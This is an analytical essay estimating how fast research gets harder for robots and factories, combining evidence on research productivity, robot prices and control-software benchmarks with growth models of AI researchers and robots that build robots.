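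The best evidence that fishing out matters is still indirect. Research effort has risen steeply in technologies as different as chips and corn without a matching rise in growth. In a review for the OECD, Clancy finds few exceptions to this pattern but cautions that changes in research institutions, rather than fishing out, could be the cause. Companies have retreated from basic science, for example, and academics may have become too concerned with citations.

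To the extent that good designs are scarce, AI researchers would face the same problem, because the set of possible robots doesn't depend on who is searching it. AI researchers could test more designs or discard bad ones before anyone builds them, but both are equivalent to making more draws. If β is 3, each doubling of the best design's quality takes an eightfold increase in the total number of draws. To lower β, AI would have to become better at picking out promising designs as the technology advances. Kortum's model excludes this because its researchers draw at random.

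### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2009) proposes instead that the cause lies in the researchers. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study longer or specialize more narrowly, but either choice reduces what one person can contribute, and narrow specialists need larger teams.

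Inventors have become older. History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers* cites Benjamin Jones's research, which found that over the 20th century the average age at a first patent rose by 6.57 years and the average age at a great technological achievement rose by 4.86 years. The change came from a collapse in great achievements by people in their 20s and 30s, not from longer lives. Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011) quotes his finding that innovators don't make up for starting later by being more productive after early middle age, and that their early productivity is closely related to the age at which they finish a PhD.

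The theory also makes predictions about teamwork and specialization. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) tested six predictions on records of individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all of them, including the prediction that teams grow as knowledge does.

It is much less clear that the burden is heavy enough to explain the measured decline. Starting 6.57 years later shortens a 40-year career by about a sixth, while research productivity in the US economy fell 41-fold. To explain a drop that large, the burden would have to act mainly through narrow expertise and the effort of coordinating teams, which are harder to measure than age. Fort and colleagues note that Jones doesn't empirically link inventors' ages and team sizes to aggregate output.

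Researchers also don't have to learn everything that came before them. Astronomers who adopted Copernicus's model of the solar system could eventually forget the elaborate circles that Ptolemy's model needed. An engineer can put a processor in a robot without knowing how to make processors. Some of the delay in scientific careers may come from the way universities train people and award grants. That explanation works less well for ordinary inventors, whose age at first patent rose even more than the age at great achievements.

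Most of this burden should disappear with AI. A company trains a model once, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. One model can combine expertise in mechanics, electronics and materials science that would take a team of people. Training a model on more knowledge costs more, but the company can spread the cost over all the copies. Some knowledge, such as a technician's sense that a machine is about to fail, may be harder to transfer because nobody has written it down.

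The burden grows as technology advances, so it is part of the measured β. Removing it would therefore lower β for researchers who no longer carry it, as well as giving research a single boost.

### Duplicated effort

Duplicated work, which Charles Jones calls "stepping on toes", is the usual reason for setting the parallel-research exponent, λ, below 1. In a survey Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two-thirds of scientists said that someone else had published their result first at least once. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites newer surveys of biologists which suggest that this is still common. Companies probably duplicate even more work, since they rarely tell their rivals which designs have failed.

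Duplication depends on how many researchers are working, and fishing out depends on how far the technology has advanced. Both have risen together, so the data can't easily separate their effects, but we can calculate how much duplication could explain. Research effort in the US economy rose 23-fold. Duplication alone would have reduced progress per unit of effort 2.2-fold if λ is 0.75, or 4.8-fold if λ is 0.5. Either would account for a substantial part of the 41-fold decline but leave most of it unexplained.

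Fort and colleagues estimate that when a company raised its R&D spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% in the late 1970s and by 4.6% in the most recent period, 2012 to 2016. Both increases are well below proportional, but they aren't estimates of λ for a whole industry. A company that spends more may run short of promising projects without repeating anyone's work, and the companies that raised spending may have had better opportunities anyway. The trend shows no sign that diminishing returns within companies have become worse.

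λ could even exceed 1, because a larger group of researchers can specialize and learn from each other. Some repetition is also useful, since it catches errors.

AI could reduce or increase duplicated research. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they may propose the same solutions. In Kortum's model, a thousand copies that all test the same design have made only one draw. A company could reduce the overlap by using different AI models or by giving each copy a different part of the problem. It could also keep a shared record of every failed test, which human researchers in rival companies can't do. And it would have no reason to let its own copies race each other.

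If a company suddenly multiplies its research workforce by 1,000, progress speeds up 1,000-fold if λ is 1, 178-fold if it is 0.75, and 32-fold if it is 0.5. Historical data are little help in determining which value would apply, because research effort in the US economy grew by only about 4% a year.

### Diluted talent

A research sector that expands quickly may have to hire less able researchers. The share of the American labor force in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% from 1960 to 2017. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the data to 2021 and again find that average ability halved.

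A national survey that follows college graduates over time shows that people who leave research earn less than those who stay. People who move into research from other graduate jobs earn more than those who stay in those jobs. If earnings reflect ability, both patterns suggest that people on the borderline between research and other jobs are less able than the average researcher, so expanding research lowers researchers' average ability.

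Most of the estimated decline in average researcher ability comes from the expansion of college education, which brought in a wider range of people. The share of graduates who become researchers has fallen, which has raised the average slightly. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially when a 2002 policy change expanded enrollment.

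Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing research spending by wages corrects for lower talent. But they use the average earnings of male graduates, and if the average graduate is less able, those earnings are lower than they would otherwise be. The same budget then counts as more researchers, so the adjustment misses much of the decline in talent that Ekerdt and Wu describe.

The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The survey data on job changes begin in the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades relies on changes in the spread of earnings and on an assumption that abilities follow a log-normal distribution. But earnings can also spread out because employers pay more for the same skills, and some of this could easily be mistaken for a change in ability.

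If the estimate is right, the effect is temporary, because ability stops falling once the research share of the workforce stops rising. Earlier studies treated the whole decline in research productivity as permanent. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which adds half a percentage point a year in a standard model. The correction is smaller for the longer series that Bloom and colleagues use. If ability halved and this explains a factor of 2 in the 41-fold decline, β falls from 3.1 to about 2.5.

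None of this would affect a workforce of identical AI researchers, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first.

### From ideas to growth

Fort and colleagues dispute a more basic assumption, that slower growth per researcher means fewer ideas per researcher. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021, which let them study how R&D leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth.

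They find that R&D has not generally become less productive at generating patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D ended the period at about 1.5 times their initial level. Using consumer prices to adjust for inflation is conservative, because skilled wages have risen faster and dividing by them would have made the increase larger. Citations from other companies also rose relative to R&D. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Their number per dollar surged in the middle of the period and then fell, but finished above its starting point.

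The link between patents and growth also appears strong. In the first five years of the data, a company whose stock of patents grew by an extra 10 percentage points had 1.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker. From 2012 to 2017, it had 3.7 points more. But the growth that all patenting companies shared, after adjusting for their patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out.

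Karthik Tadepalli's essay in Asterisk magazine uses the 2025 version of this research to argue that ideas are as easy to find as ever but harder to sell. In his example, seed companies keep inventing better varieties, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or consider them risky. Yields would stagnate, and the method of Bloom and colleagues would show research productivity falling even though the research had succeeded.

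Tadepalli thinks something similar has happened across the economy. He cites research by Decker and colleagues showing that the average company's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive companies have gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of the loss of dynamism to companies that fail to catch up with the leaders. If this is correct, increasing competition would help growth more than improving laboratories would.

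This is a plausible explanation for the slowdown in American productivity growth, but the slowdown accounts for less than a factor of 2 in the 41-fold decline in research productivity. Markets could explain the rest only if they had become many times worse at using ideas, starting long before the 1990s.

Chips are an even harder case for Tadepalli, because a weak market might reduce sales of a better chip but wouldn't change its transistor density. Crop yields do depend on what farmers plant, so the seed example could apply to them. But a constant delay in adoption would leave the growth rate of yields unchanged. Slow adoption could explain the 52-fold decline in research productivity for corn only if farmers had become steadily slower to adopt new seeds and the delay had grown enormously.

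Patents are also an awkward way to count ideas, because the estimate of β depends on how much each patent is assumed to improve technology. If technology is proportional to the number of patents, the same number of new patents each year is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock, so a constant number of patents per engineer implies a β of 1. If every patent instead improves technology by a fixed percentage, as in Kortum's model, the same constant number implies a β of 0. Fort and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and say their results don't guarantee that more R&D would make ideas grow faster.

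Charles Jones's model of ideas as recipes predicts that the number of patents will grow. When excellent combinations of ingredients are very rare, each new idea is a smaller percentage improvement, so steady growth requires the number of new ideas per year to rise exponentially. Jones cites the rise in patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications as evidence. A growing number of patents may therefore be a sign that ideas are getting harder to find.

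The stronger link between patents and company growth doesn't refute this. Fort and colleagues compare percentage growth in a company's patents with percentage growth in its sales per worker. A company with 200 patents has to add twice as many as a company with 100 to get the same predicted gain. So the link could strengthen even while each additional patent became less valuable. Tadepalli notes that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, and interprets this as markets rewarding good ideas less. It could equally mean that the average idea has become smaller.

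Some of the study's results also point the other way. Fort and colleagues ran 18 tests for a general decline in patenting after adjusting for research inputs, and found a statistically significant decline in only two. But one of those two, which adjusts the number of patents for R&D spending, is the most direct test of the claim. Among publicly traded companies, patents per dollar of R&D were lower at the end of the period than at the start.

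Rising patents per dollar for American companies as a whole may reveal little about research on robots and other machines, because manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s as software, telecommunications and service companies took over. In 1994, Kortum reported that patents per unit of real R&D had declined in every American manufacturing industry with available data. Fort and colleagues add that their data may underestimate the growth that ideas bring, because the data cover only sales by American establishments and many companies now design products in the United States but make them abroad.

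Other measures of ideas are less encouraging than patent counts. Clancy reports that the number of scientific papers per author was stable during the 20th century and has risen slightly since, but the share of Nobel Prizes awarded for discoveries made in the preceding 20 years fell from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about 50%. Milojević, also cited by Clancy, found that the number of distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles had generally grown since 1900 but began to fall after 2005. As Clancy says, all of these are proxies, and it isn't clear how to count ideas themselves.

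Fort and colleagues' results still weaken the case for treating the economy-wide β of 3.1 as purely a measure of how hard it is to invent things. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies these results to AI and concludes that millions of artificial geniuses might not bring a productivity boom. If the obstacles are regulation, an aging population or the slow spread of ideas between companies, more ideas won't remove them.

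An automated robot industry might avoid some of these obstacles. A company that owned both the laboratory and the factories could use a better design in all of them without waiting for competitors to learn about it. But it would still have to satisfy regulators and replace existing machines before the design could speed up production.

### How much of β carries over?

A rough calculation for the US economy shows how much the human causes could matter. A 41-fold decline in research productivity and a β of 3.1 imply that TFP rose about 3.3-fold. If diluted talent explains a factor of 2 in the decline, and duplication explains a further factor of about 1.8 (with a λ of 0.75), an 11-fold decline remains and β is about 2.0. The burden of knowledge and the weaker conversion of ideas into growth would reduce β further, but nobody has a comparable estimate for either. β would fall below 1 only if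 all the corrections together left a decline of less than 3.3-fold.

So a β measured on human researchers probably overstates how quickly ideas would get harder for AI to find, though we don't know by how much. A given expansion of research still might not bring faster progress, because λ could be lower for AI researchers than for people.

| Cause | Main evidence | Main doubt | Would it bind AI researchers? |
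|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing out | Research effort has risen steeply in chips, crops and the whole economy without a matching rise in growth | Discoveries can open up new designs, and institutions may explain some of the decline | Yes, because the scarcity is in the designs, though AI may search more selectively |
| Burden of knowledge | Inventors are older at their first patent and work in larger teams | Later starts alone explain very little of the decline | Mostly no, because copies share one model's training |
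| Duplicated effort (λ below 1) | Scientists often lose races to publish the same result | Specialization may offset it, and λ is hard to measure | Unclear, because copies may think alike but can share every result |
| Diluted talent | Earnings data imply that average researcher ability has halved since 1960 | Earnings are an imperfect measure of ability | No, because every copy is equally able |
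| Weaker passage from ideas to growth | Patents per dollar of R&D have risen, but growth common to all patenting companies has fallen since the early 1990s | Patents may be getting smaller, and chip density doesn't depend on markets | Partly, depending on regulation and on who owns the factories |

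## How fast do robots and factories improve, and at what research cost?

Nobody seems to have measured research productivity for robots the way Bloom and colleagues did for chips and crops. Records of how fast robots have improved are patchy and inconsistent, and records of the research behind those improvements are worse. Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021) come closest in *Measuring Robot Quality*. They found that the quality of Japanese robots stopped improving after about 2010, and suggested that Bloom and colleagues' hypothesis "may apply to robot production as well". However, they had no data on research effort to test it.

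### Improvement rates estimated from patents

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives the broadest estimates of how fast technologies improve. Earlier researchers had tracked performance over long periods for only about 30 technologies. Singh and colleagues found a feature of patents that matched those measured rates, then used it to estimate the rates for nearly all other technologies.

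Singh and colleagues first sorted 5.1 million US patents, granted from 1976 to 2015, into technologies. The US patent office filed patents under both an American and an international classification, and patents that share a class in both usually do a similar job using similar knowledge. For example, about 20,400 patents are in both the American and the international class for internal combustion engines. Dropping groups with fewer than 100 patents left 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of the patents.

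They then calculated each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Old patents and patents in fields that cite a lot would score highly just because of their age or field, so they compared each score with the scores in 1,000 randomly reshuffled versions of the citation network. The final score runs from 0 to 1. Across the 30 measured technologies, average centrality correlates at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. The fitted equation makes the rate proportional to e^(6.2X), where X is a technology's average centrality, so a technology that averages 0.6 should improve nearly twice as fast as one that averages 0.5. Singh and colleagues think centrality predicts improvement because technologies with central patents borrow more from advances in other fields.

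Estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for software that manages computer networks. The 20 fastest-improving technologies all depend on software. The average rate is 19.2%, but a minority of very fast technologies raise the average, and more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year.

The improvement rate people quote for robotics is 18.5% a year. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* takes it from a Wall Street Journal article of September 2021. The 2020 paper gives rates only for the 50 largest, 20 fastest and 20 slowest technologies, and robotics is not among them. Singh and colleagues also built a website for looking up other technologies, and the newspaper may have found the number there. If so, it's hard to know which patents were counted as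 robotics. If the estimate uses the same patents as the paper, it stops in 2015 and misses most of the recent progress in robot software.

At 18.5% a year, robotics would be improving faster than at least three in five technologies. The newspaper article treated that rate as unimpressive because the average is 19%, but most technologies are well below the average. At 18.5%, performance doubles in about four years, at the slow end of the one to four years that Davidson and Hadshar guess for robot technology.

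A robot is also a bundle of technologies, and the paper's estimates for its parts differ a great deal.

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 2 |
| Image analysis | 42.1% | 2 |
| Robotics (as quoted in the press) | 18.5% | 4 |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 6 |
| Molding and heat treatment of plastics | 11.4% | 6 |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 |
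| Lubricants | 3.4% | 21 |

The paper gives no rates for gearboxes or bearings. They probably improve at a rate closer to that of motors than that of chips, because most of the 134 technologies that improve by less than 5% a year are mechanical or miscellaneous. So a robot's sensing and computing electronics have been improving several times as fast as the parts that move it.

These rates describe performance, such as the power of a motor of a given weight, and a better motor isn't necessarily cheaper to make.

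Singh and colleagues also found that technologies with more patents hardly improve any faster. The number of patents, their stand-in for research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. They take this as evidence against the view that more R&D brings faster improvement. But Jones's idea production function predicts a similar pattern. In steady growth, a technology's improvement rate depends on how fast its research effort is growing, not on how large it is, so a big field and a small field can improve at the same rate if their effort grows equally fast. An earlier result that Singh and colleagues cite is harder to reconcile with the function. It found that technologies kept improving exponentially even when their yearly number of patents didn't grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues' explanation is that advances in other fields matter more than a field's own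 research.

### What robots cost

Prices are a closer measure of the resources needed to build a robot, which the robot doubling time depends on. If a robot of the same quality sells for half as much and the maker's profit margin hasn't changed, building it takes about half the resources.

Since 1990, the Bank of Japan has published a price index for industrial robots, which it tries to adjust for changes in quality. Fujiwara and colleagues report that the index fell through the 1990s, fell more slowly in the 2000s, and was almost flat from 2010 to 2018. From 1990 to 2010 it fell by no more than half, an improvement of at most 3.5% a year.

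Fujiwara and colleagues used the index to work out how the quality of the average robot had changed. They divided the prices manufacturers actually charged by the Bank's index, taking those prices from the Japan Robot Association, which records sales by industry and task. If the average price falls by 10% while the price of a robot of fixed quality stays the same, the average robot sold must be about 10% worse. Such varied prices can reasonably be averaged in several ways, so they tried 12. On most of these measures, quality per robot rose by about 1% a year in the 2000s. In the 2010s, quality fell on ten of the 12 measures, and its growth was slower than in the 2000s on 11, typically by two or three percentage points a year.

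Fujiwara and colleagues attribute the fall in quality to a shift in sales toward cheaper, simpler robots. That shift isn't necessarily bad for an industry trying to expand, because two simple robots may be more useful than one sophisticated one. The flat index is more worrying, because it implies that a given sum bought no more robot in 2018 than in 2010.

However, the index may miss the kind of progress that would shorten the doubling time. The Bank often adjusts for quality by asking manufacturers how much more or less a new model costs to produce, and treating the difference as a change in quality. In 2008 it used this method for 48% of the items in general-purpose machinery, the category that includes industrial robots. Suppose cheaper motors cut the cost of making a robot from $80,000 to $60,000, and the maker lowers its price from $100,000 to $80,000. The robot does everything it did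 before, but the Bank would record a $20,000 drop in quality and no change in the quality-adjusted price. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper parts could have caused some of the measured decline in quality, and that their data don't capture improvements in the software that controls robots.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to technology. The South China Morning Post reported a price war among Chinese robot makers when demand was weak, which can lower prices by shrinking margins rather than improving designs. Strong foreign competition may also have pushed down Japanese prices. Price trends also differ by type of robot. *Robots and Employment*, a study of Japanese industry by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2020), finds that welding robots became much cheaper but assembly robots less so. In building robots, assembly is harder to automate than welding, so the slower decline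 may be more relevant.

Humanoid robots' list prices have dropped quickly, which makes them look like an exception, but a few years of prices can't separate the returns to research from the effect of cumulative production on cost. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and a lighter model, the R1, at $5,900 in 2025. Nobody adjusts these prices for quality, and the R1 is less capable than the G1. A new product also goes from a handful of units to mass production within a few years, which lowers its cost regardless of how much research takes place.

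Factories as a whole have done no better than the Japanese price index. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP in US manufacturing has been roughly flat since about 2010. This measure counts energy, materials and purchased services as inputs along with labor and capital, which in principle is close to what an industry needs to reproduce itself. Research effort is still growing, so dividing its growth rate by a rate of improvement near zero gives an enormous β that means very little. Manufacturing also includes food, paper and furniture, so the flat total could hide fast progress in the few industries that make machines. Still, anyone who expects factories to improve as quickly as chips has to explain why a decade of better chips and software did so little for the average factory.

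### Control software

The fastest recent progress has been in the software that decides how a robot moves. Most industrial robots don't need much of it, because they repeat the same programmed motion thousands of times in a place engineers have designed around them. The software matters for robots that have to see what is in front of them and adapt.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, assessed the best robot available for each task in February 2026.

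| Task | Best reliability | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | In commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% | About 4 times slower than a person | Works in the laboratory |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower | Severe limits even in the laboratory |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Not attempted in full | 27 seconds for one rigid plug in an easier setting | Severe limits even in the laboratory |
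| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Only fragments of the task | Not measured | Early research |

The tasks at the bottom of the table most resemble building a robot, which involves screws, flexible cables and many differently shaped parts. One encouraging exception is CATL, the Chinese battery maker, which had humanoid robots plugging connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, with a claimed reliability of 99% at human speed.

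Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle for robots was transferring skills to new objects and places, more than speed. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, which at a quarter of human speed equals five hours of human work. They also report a disagreement about how much dexterity matters in manufacturing. One view is that companies have already split factory work into simple motions for ordinary machines and thinking tasks for people, leaving few jobs that need a skilled robot hand. The other is that flexible robots would let small factories automate when they can't afford a custom assembly line. An industry expanding as fast as possible would constantly build new factories and change its products, so flexibility would probably be worth more to it than to a present-day car plant.

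Parts of this picture were out of date by November 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many tests into an index that scores each control program by its odds of beating an older one called π0. The best program's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in that year, then to 43% in those three months. On tasks that need precision, the odds did not measurably improve for a year, then rose 21-fold.

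Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practiced ten household and industrial tasks five times each, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten unfamiliar scenes with new rooms, lighting and task details. The test therefore measures the kind of transfer that Rivière and Denain found missing, although a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real hardware. The two highest-ranked programs were general language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

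General models can also supervise a specialized program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Anthropic found that early models made such programs perform much worse by interfering. The best recent models reduce the program's performance only slightly, and they help with tasks it can't do alone.

Google DeepMind announced its latest model for controlling robots in November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In the most relevant trial, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik used the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, and succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts there were, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot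 kept pace with the line. Its 4% failure rate is also several times that of the warehouse systems companies already use, which fail less than 1% of the time.

DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Some individual gains were much larger, with success rising from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026).

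Results like these can't be linked into a long series. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives a 32% success rate for a dustpan task with the previous version of the same model, while the November comparison starts from 0%, presumably with a different robot or setup. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments between control programs because real-world tests are expensive and no two are quite alike. Playground's odds follow a similar approach.

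Odds of success are a poor measure of the technology level, A. When a robot improves from 90% to 99% success, its odds rise 11-fold, but it completes only 10% more tasks. The improvement is worth more when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it. With 20 such steps, a robot that is 90% reliable at each step finishes the job 12% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable finishes it 82% of the time. Once robots almost always succeed, better odds can't double output again.

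Better reliability mostly affects when robots can run a factory without people. After that, the doubling time depends on how fast the robots work and how much they and their factories cost to build. Software can help with speed. If robots that are three to ten times slower than people caught up with them, output per robot would double 1.6 to 3.3 times. Further gains are possible, since some warehouse robots already unload boxes faster than people do, but motors and joints increasingly set the limit. A robot's size, shape and layout largely determine what it can do, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026).

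Software can also make robots cheaper by replacing hardware. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with the designer of a set of household challenges that he expected to require a sense of touch. The company Physical Intelligence trained its robots on more human demonstrations, and they completed tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter with cameras alone. A robot that doesn't need force sensors is cheaper to build, but computing also costs money. Playground projects that, if recent progress continues for a year, the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, but each task will take minutes and cost about $12.

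### How fast is research effort growing?

No published data series tracks research effort in robotics, so patents are the usual substitute. Studies cited by Singh and colleagues found that patent numbers are correlated with R&D spending. Patsnap, a company that sells patent data, counted 1,386 robotics filings in 2017, 1,995 in 2020 and 1,706 in 2023. Filings grew 13% a year up to the 2020 peak, but only 3.5% a year from 2017 to 2023. Later counts are incomplete because patent offices publish applications after a delay.

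This is weak evidence, and Patsnap's selection must be far from all robotics research. IFI Claims' *Beyond human* found more than 11,000 references in five years to the patent code for surgical robots alone, ahead of 8,600 for robots that use vision to guide their movements. Surgery's lead is also a problem, because a better surgical robot may save lives but probably does little to reduce the cost of building machines.

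The success of general language models makes robotics research harder to define. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic developed its best model mainly to control robots, yet those models now outperform models built for that purpose. Counting none of their development as robotics research would suggest that robot control improved with almost no research effort, while counting all of it would suggest that effort rose enormously, making a ninefold improvement in odds less remarkable. Bloom and colleagues could use patent shares to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research spending went to chips, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model that both writes software and controls robots.

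If Singh and colleagues are right that technologies improve largely through advances in other fields, then robots have benefited from work on chips, batteries and cameras that isn't counted in robotics budgets. A company that multiplied only its research on robots would miss part of what has driven progress so far. An automated industry would need AI to do research on nearly everything that goes into a factory.

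### An illustrative β

Suppose, for lack of a better number, that research effort on robots grows by 10% a year and that λ is 1. If robotics improves by 18.5% a year, β is 10/18.5, or about 0.54, which is only a little above the estimates for chips. If we instead use the 4% annual improvement in quality-adjusted price, β is 10/4, or 2.5, which is not far below the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy.

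The choice of research effort measure also matters, as the table shows. Its slowest growth rate for effort matches the growth in patent filings that Patsnap counted from 2017 to 2023, and its fastest allows for some of the spending on general AI.

| Measure of improvement | β if effort grows 3.5% a year | β if effort grows 10% | β if effort grows 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics patents, 18.5% a year | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
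| Electric motor patents, 8.8% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Robot prices, 4% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5 |

The 4% is too high if the Bank of Japan's index is right, because that index improved by at most 3.5% a year before 2010 and hardly at all afterward. But the Bank's method probably understates progress.

In an industry that doubles its stock of robots every year, doubling research effort once would eventually cut the doubling time from 12 months to a little over three if β is 0.54, but only to about nine if β is 2.5.

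The numerator is a guess, and the denominators come from different countries and years and use different definitions of improvement, so these values are not estimates in the sense that Bloom and colleagues' figure for chips is. They are useful for showing which measurement would change the answer most.

### Measuring the cost of the whole loop

For robots that build robots, the right measure of improvement is the cost of reproducing everything the industry uses, including robots, machine tools, furnaces, buildings, power supplies, trucks, steel, copper and electricity. Even if robots were free, the industry would still have to produce everything else to double in size.

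Suppose that reproducing $100 of this industry takes $30 of robots and $70 of everything else, in fixed proportions. Robots' performance per dollar improves by 18.5% a year, and that of everything else by 2%. In the first year, the industry improves by 6.4%. After ten years, the robots cost only $5.50 and everything else costs $57, so even very fast progress in robots barely lowers the total cost, and the industry improves by only 3.4% in the tenth year. If research effort grows by 10% a year throughout, the apparent β rises from about 1.6 to about 2.9. This rise comes from robots' shrinking share of the cost, not from robots or anything else becoming harder to improve at its usual rate.

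The shares in this example are invented, but real costs shift in the same direction. Whatever improves fastest becomes a smaller part of the cost, and the slower parts determine more and more of the total. This also helps explain how chips could improve so much while manufacturing TFP stood still, since chips are a small share of what most factories spend.

Companies can soften the effect by using more of whatever has become cheap. They already use cameras and software in place of force sensors, and a factory with very cheap robots might use crude machine tools and let the robots correct the errors. AI researchers could also concentrate on the expensive parts, which human engineers may have neglected because the market for a slightly cheaper furnace is small. If so, the past improvement rate of furnaces would understate what research could achieve. There may be a floor on material costs,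 but an industry that improves 2% a year could also be slow because few people are working to improve it.

So the β of about 0.5 that follows from the robotics patent figure is probably too low for an industry that has to reproduce all of its equipment, because it describes the performance of one fast-improving part rather than its cost. A value between 1 and 3 seems a more reasonable guess, though it is based on human research, and no data series exists for the research effort it depends on. The most useful new evidence would be a price index for complete production lines, adjusted for what they can produce rather than what they cost to make, along with the research spending of the companies that supply them.

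## What happens to growth when AI does the research and robots build robots?

If β is between 1 and 3, each doubling of an industry's technology level means it needs two to eight times as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply that effort. If a company switched on a huge number of AI researchers at once, the result would be a burst of progress that fades. Progress could keep going if a growing robot industry kept building more computers for AI researchers to run on.

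### A thousand times as many researchers

Suppose a technology is improving by 5% a year when AI multiplies research effort by M, and effort then stays at its new level. Writing A₀ for the technology level before the jump and g₀ for the 5% growth rate, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = g₀ × M^λ × (A/A₀)^(−β)

and the technology level after t years is

A/A₀ = (1 + β × g₀ × M^λ × t)^(1/β)

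The table compares ten years of progress with and without a thousandfold jump, assuming that λ is 1.

| β | Improvement in ten years, no jump | Improvement in ten years, 1,000 times the effort | Years until growth is back to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (corn seeds) | 1.2-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 |
| 3.1 (US economy) | 1.4-fold | 11-fold | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 500-fold | 20 |
| 0.2 (chip density) | 1.6-fold | ten billion-fold | 100 |

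Most of the gain comes early. If β is 3.1, the technology level doubles in the first 18 days, again over the next five months, and a third time after another 3.6 years. The fourth doubling takes 31 years. After 6.4 years, progress is back to 5% a year, even though there are still a thousand times as many researchers as before. With a million times as many, the technology would improve 99-fold in ten years, but progress would still slow to 5% a year after about 6.4 years.

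A large enough jump in research could transform an automated industry, even if it led to only a temporary burst of progress and robots were as hard to improve as corn. If the number of robots initially doubles every 12 months, designs that are three times as good would cut the doubling time to about four months, and designs 11 times as good would cut it to just over one month.

For chips, the formula gives an absurd result. If designs were ten billion times as good, the industry could double in three thousandths of a second, and no factory could build anything in that time. The formula has no upper limit on A, so it can't be right over such a range. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats all models of explosive growth this way, saying that they may describe part of the path well, but some limit that the equations leave out takes over before anything reaches infinity.

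If AI researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the burst may be smaller. For the US economy, a λ of 0.75 goes with a β of about 2.3, which makes the improvement over ten years 10-fold instead of 11-fold. If β is instead 3.1 and only AI researchers duplicate work, the improvement falls to 6-fold.

### When the industry builds its own researchers

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a fixed population of automated researchers can't sustain exponential growth in this kind of model. But the population can grow if robots can build more computers.

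A simple model needs only two equations. It is a rough guide to how β affects the robot doubling time, not a published forecast. The first equation describes production:

dK/dt = s × A × K

K is the stock of robots, factories and other machines, and s is the share of their output that the industry reinvests. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret A in an equation like this as the number of machines one machine can build per year. Without wear and tear, K doubles every 0.69/(s × A) years, so doubling A halves the doubling time.

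The second equation describes research. Suppose a constant share of the machines are computers running AI researchers, so that research effort is proportional to K. If λ is 1, then

dA/dt = c × K × A^(1−β)

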